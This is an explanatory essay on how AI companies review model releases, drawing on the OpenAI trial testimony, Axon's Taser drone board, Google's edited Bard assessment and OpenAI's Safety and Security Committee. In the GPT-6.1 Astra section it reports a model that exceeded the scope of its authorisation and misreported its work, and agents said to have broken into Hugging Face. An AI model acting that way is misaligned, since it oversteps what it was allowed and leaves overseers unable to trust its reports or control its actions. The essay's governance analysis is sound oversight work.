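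Murati's testimony is evidence of what Altman told her and what she believed, but he could have misunderstood the lawyers. She also now runs a competing AI company, which gives her some interest in the outcome. However, she testified under oath, and she was not simply an opponent of Altman's. She said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify removing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

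### What OpenAI's directors knew

The directors could overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but some of them said they often didn't know what he was doing. McCauley and another former director, Helen Toner, testified at the trial (Fortune, 2026). On one day, jurors heard McCauley, Campbell and an expert on nonprofit governance each suggest that OpenAI wasn't properly fulfilling its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Musk's lawyers used Toner's and Murati's testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

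Toner had made her complaint in more detail in a podcast interview two years earlier. She said Altman had made the directors' job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). She has also said that he misled them on multiple occasions about the company's safety procedures, according to Quartz.

Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so jurors had reason to treat her evidence with caution. But her complaint is consistent with Toner's, and Toner had no such connection to Musk.

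These complaints concern OpenAI's directors, not the DSB, but they bear on whether directors can help a review board that staff have bypassed. The directors had the strongest formal power in the company, and in November 2023 they used it to remove Altman. He returned within days, after employees threatened to leave en masse. Dismissing a chief executive is also a drastic response to one skipped review, and directors can't reverse a release they haven't heard about.

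Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to Musk's AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That comparison is relevant to Musk's motives, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI let a model skip review.

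In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding charitable purpose (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman misled Murati, and it doesn't contradict Microsoft's confirmation of the test in India.

### Axon's Taser drone

In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, asked its ethics board of outside advisers about a drone that could fire a Taser. According to statements the board's members published that June, they voted eight to four against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might save them from having to fire a gun. They knew Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need.

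On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings and planned to put them in schools. Board members had pleaded with the company beforehand to pull back, and the board publicly objected the same day. Within days, Axon said it was pausing the project, and nine members resigned, writing that they had lost faith in the company as a responsible partner. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said it was unfortunate that they had left before the company could address their technical questions.

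If the pilot had needed the board's approval, it would have failed under majority rule, a two-thirds rule or unanimity, because only four of the 12 voters supported it. The result was unusually clear, but the vote was only advisory, so the board couldn't stop the company.

The project Axon announced, drones for schools, also differed from the limited police trial its board had voted on. Even a binding vote might not have covered the new plan unless the board's charter required another review after a major change. An AI company could similarly ask its board about a small test with selected customers and then release the model to everyone.

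Still, the vote gave the members a specific result to publish, and a count of eight to four was harder for Axon to dismiss than a statement that advisers had concerns would have been. If the board had needed consensus to make a recommendation, the four supporters could have blocked it, and the objectors would have had only their personal opinions to cite.

It's hard to tell how much the resignations contributed to the pause, since many people outside the board also criticised the drone. The members could afford to resign because they had careers elsewhere, whereas an employee on an internal board would lose her salary. A member can also protest this way only once, and resigning leaves the company with fewer critics on its board.

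### The edited assessment of Bard

In March 2023, as Google was preparing to release Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, two employees who reviewed AI products recommended against the launch because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The New York Times reported the following month that Jen Gennai, who led their group, had changed their risk assessment. According to people familiar with the process, she removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

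Gennai disputed that description. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks for Google to consider. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether it should go ahead. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

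Both sides therefore agree that Gennai edited the document but disagree about whether her edits made it more accurate. A manager who finds a mistake in a risk assessment should correct it. But if she had sent the senior leaders both versions with her reasons for each change, they could have judged the corrections themselves. If they received only hers, they may not have known that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch.

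Gennai's point about experiments matters at least as much as the edits. If calling a product an experiment means reviewers can't recommend against it, whoever chooses that label also decides how much power the reviewers have. The label may be reasonable for a test with 50 employees, but Google opened Bard to members of the public, even if only a limited number at first.

A board can't make up for warnings it never sees by changing its voting rule. In the seven-member example, suppose someone edits the reports so that unsafe models look just like safe ones. Each member then objects to 20% of unsafe models instead of 70%. Under majority rule, the board stops only about 3% of unsafe models. With individual vetoes, it stops 79% of them, but also 79% of safe models, so it does no better than chance at telling the two apart.

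### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and stopping it from getting lazy when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

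Jain explained why OpenAI held the model back but didn't say who made the decision. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have decided, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Jain might have been that delegate or just explaining someone else's decision. CBS News mentions neither the SAG nor the directors' Safety and Security Committee.

The SAG may have recommended against release and the leadership may have agreed. Alternatively, the leadership may have been more cautious than the SAG, or the directors' committee may have stepped in. It's also possible that none of these bodies had a formal role and the team responsible decided the model wasn't ready, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Jain's comparison with laziness fits this last explanation quite well. However, OpenAI's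 agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, so by September a model that ignored the limits of its authorisation was clearly a safety problem too.

Even the SAG's membership is unclear. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's new framework didn't identify the members. A spokesperson named the chair as Sandhini Agarwal, who was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". The position rotates, so someone else may have held it by the time OpenAI withheld the model. A former employee told the newsletter that people inside the company had trouble finding out what OpenAI had promised on safety and whether it had kept those promises.

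The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons, but very weak evidence that the SAG can force it to.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The directors' committee, which OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024, began as an advisory body to the full board of directors. Bret Taylor chaired it, and Altman was one of its four directors. Five senior employees also took part, including the heads of preparedness and security. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards, so Altman, as chief executive, was helping to review his own company's work.

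After that review, the company reorganised the committee, which OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described as an independent committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was now its chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Altman was no longer a member, and a spokesperson later declined to tell Obsolete why. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how independent the committee could be when all its members also sat on OpenAI's board. It was at least more independent of the executives than before, which matters more than independence from the board if its purpose is to check the executives' decisions.

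The 2024 update gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This wording leaves open whether the committee could delay a release alone. The directors already had some power over releases, since OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework let them reverse the executives' safety decisions, as Anna Tong reported in 2023. The committee was a smaller group whose job was to look for reasons to use that power.

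OpenAI made stronger commitments in October 2025, when it was restructuring its for-profit business and needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the change. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out the terms in a statement of no objection. The committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter does not sit on the for-profit company's board but may attend its meetings and receive the information its directors get.

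This power resembles the one-way override of research ethics boards. The commitment is harder to abandon than an ordinary company policy, because OpenAI would have to answer to a state official if it ignored the committee's order.

OpenAI hasn't published how the committee's members vote. Releases don't wait for the committee's approval, so if it still has four members and needs three votes to halt a release, two unsure members can let the release go ahead by not voting to halt it.

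The company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, but the committee also meets representatives of the safety and security teams. It could learn about an edited report or a skipped review in those meetings if members can choose whom they speak to and meet them without an executive present. Kolter's access to the for-profit board's information helps less if executives also withhold information from the directors, as Toner alleged they did with the earlier board.

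There is little public evidence that the committee has used its powers. It reviewed the safety evaluations for o1, an early reasoning model, and OpenAI released the model. In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had put certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

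A committee that never halts a release might be too weak, or executives might fix problems in advance because they expect it to object. People outside OpenAI can't tell which is true. If the committee did stop GPT-6.1 Astra, announcing the decision would have been the easiest way to show that it had real power.

### Referral, information and the cost of an override

The table compares the cases. "Referral" means whether the project had to go to reviewers at all.

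| Case | Referral | Control of information | Who decided | Cost of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | apparently required, but Microsoft didn't wait | OpenAI's directors learned informally | Microsoft | no known penalty; testimony years later |
| Model in Murati's testimony | required unless exempt | depended on Altman's account until Murati acted | no bypass in the end | none, because the DSB reviewed it |
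| Axon's drone | Axon asked for advice on a narrower plan | Axon chose the plan it described | Axon, against an 8–4 vote | public objections and nine resignations |
| Bard | reviewed, but as an "experiment" | the reviewers' manager edited their assessment | senior leaders | critical press reports weeks later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | unknown | unknown | unknown person or body at OpenAI | OpenAI didn't go ahead |

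In the first four cases, a different voting threshold would probably have changed nothing. The DSB didn't vote before the test in India, Murati intervened before any vote, Axon could ignore its board whatever the count, and Google's two reviewers agreed. This supports the view that companies should fix referral and the flow of information before they worry about how many votes a release needs.

However, these cases probably understate how much the voting rule matters, because outsiders are least likely to hear about the cases in which the voting threshold decided the outcome. An employee who sees the company skip a review or rewrite a report has a story that a journalist will want. But when a board follows its rules and approves a dangerous model by four votes to three, the three who lost may never mention it outside the company.

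Mandatory referral would have made the most difference in India. It works best when someone other than the product team enforces it, such as the engineers who control access to the company's servers. They could refuse to connect any new model to a public product without a recorded decision from the board. The company would still have to define what counts as a new model, because a board that had to approve every minor update would soon approve them without reading them. Whoever writes that definition needs to be independent of the team that wants to launch.

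Bard's reviewers needed a way to reach the decision-makers directly, which mandatory referral alone wouldn't have given them. Axon's board had already told the company what it thought, so more information wouldn't have helped. The board needed either a binding vote or some way to attach greater consequences to ignoring its advice.

Public resignations put pressure on Axon over its decision, but an internal board can't rely on them. A company could instead require any executive who overrides the board to send the directors her reasons and the board's objections before the launch. She could still go ahead, but she would have to defend the decision while the directors had time to reverse it. This would take perhaps an hour for an executive who is confident in her reasons, and would mainly burden one who wants to keep the objection from the directors.

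None of this applies to an executive who bypasses the board, because there is no decision to override. A company that punishes overrides but ignores bypasses gives its executives a reason to skip the review. A company should therefore treat a skipped review as at least as serious as an override, even when the model turns out to be harmless. Campbell's concern about precedent applies here. If staff see that nothing happened to people who skipped a review for a low-risk test, they have less reason to wait for the board when the risk is higher and the launch is more urgent.
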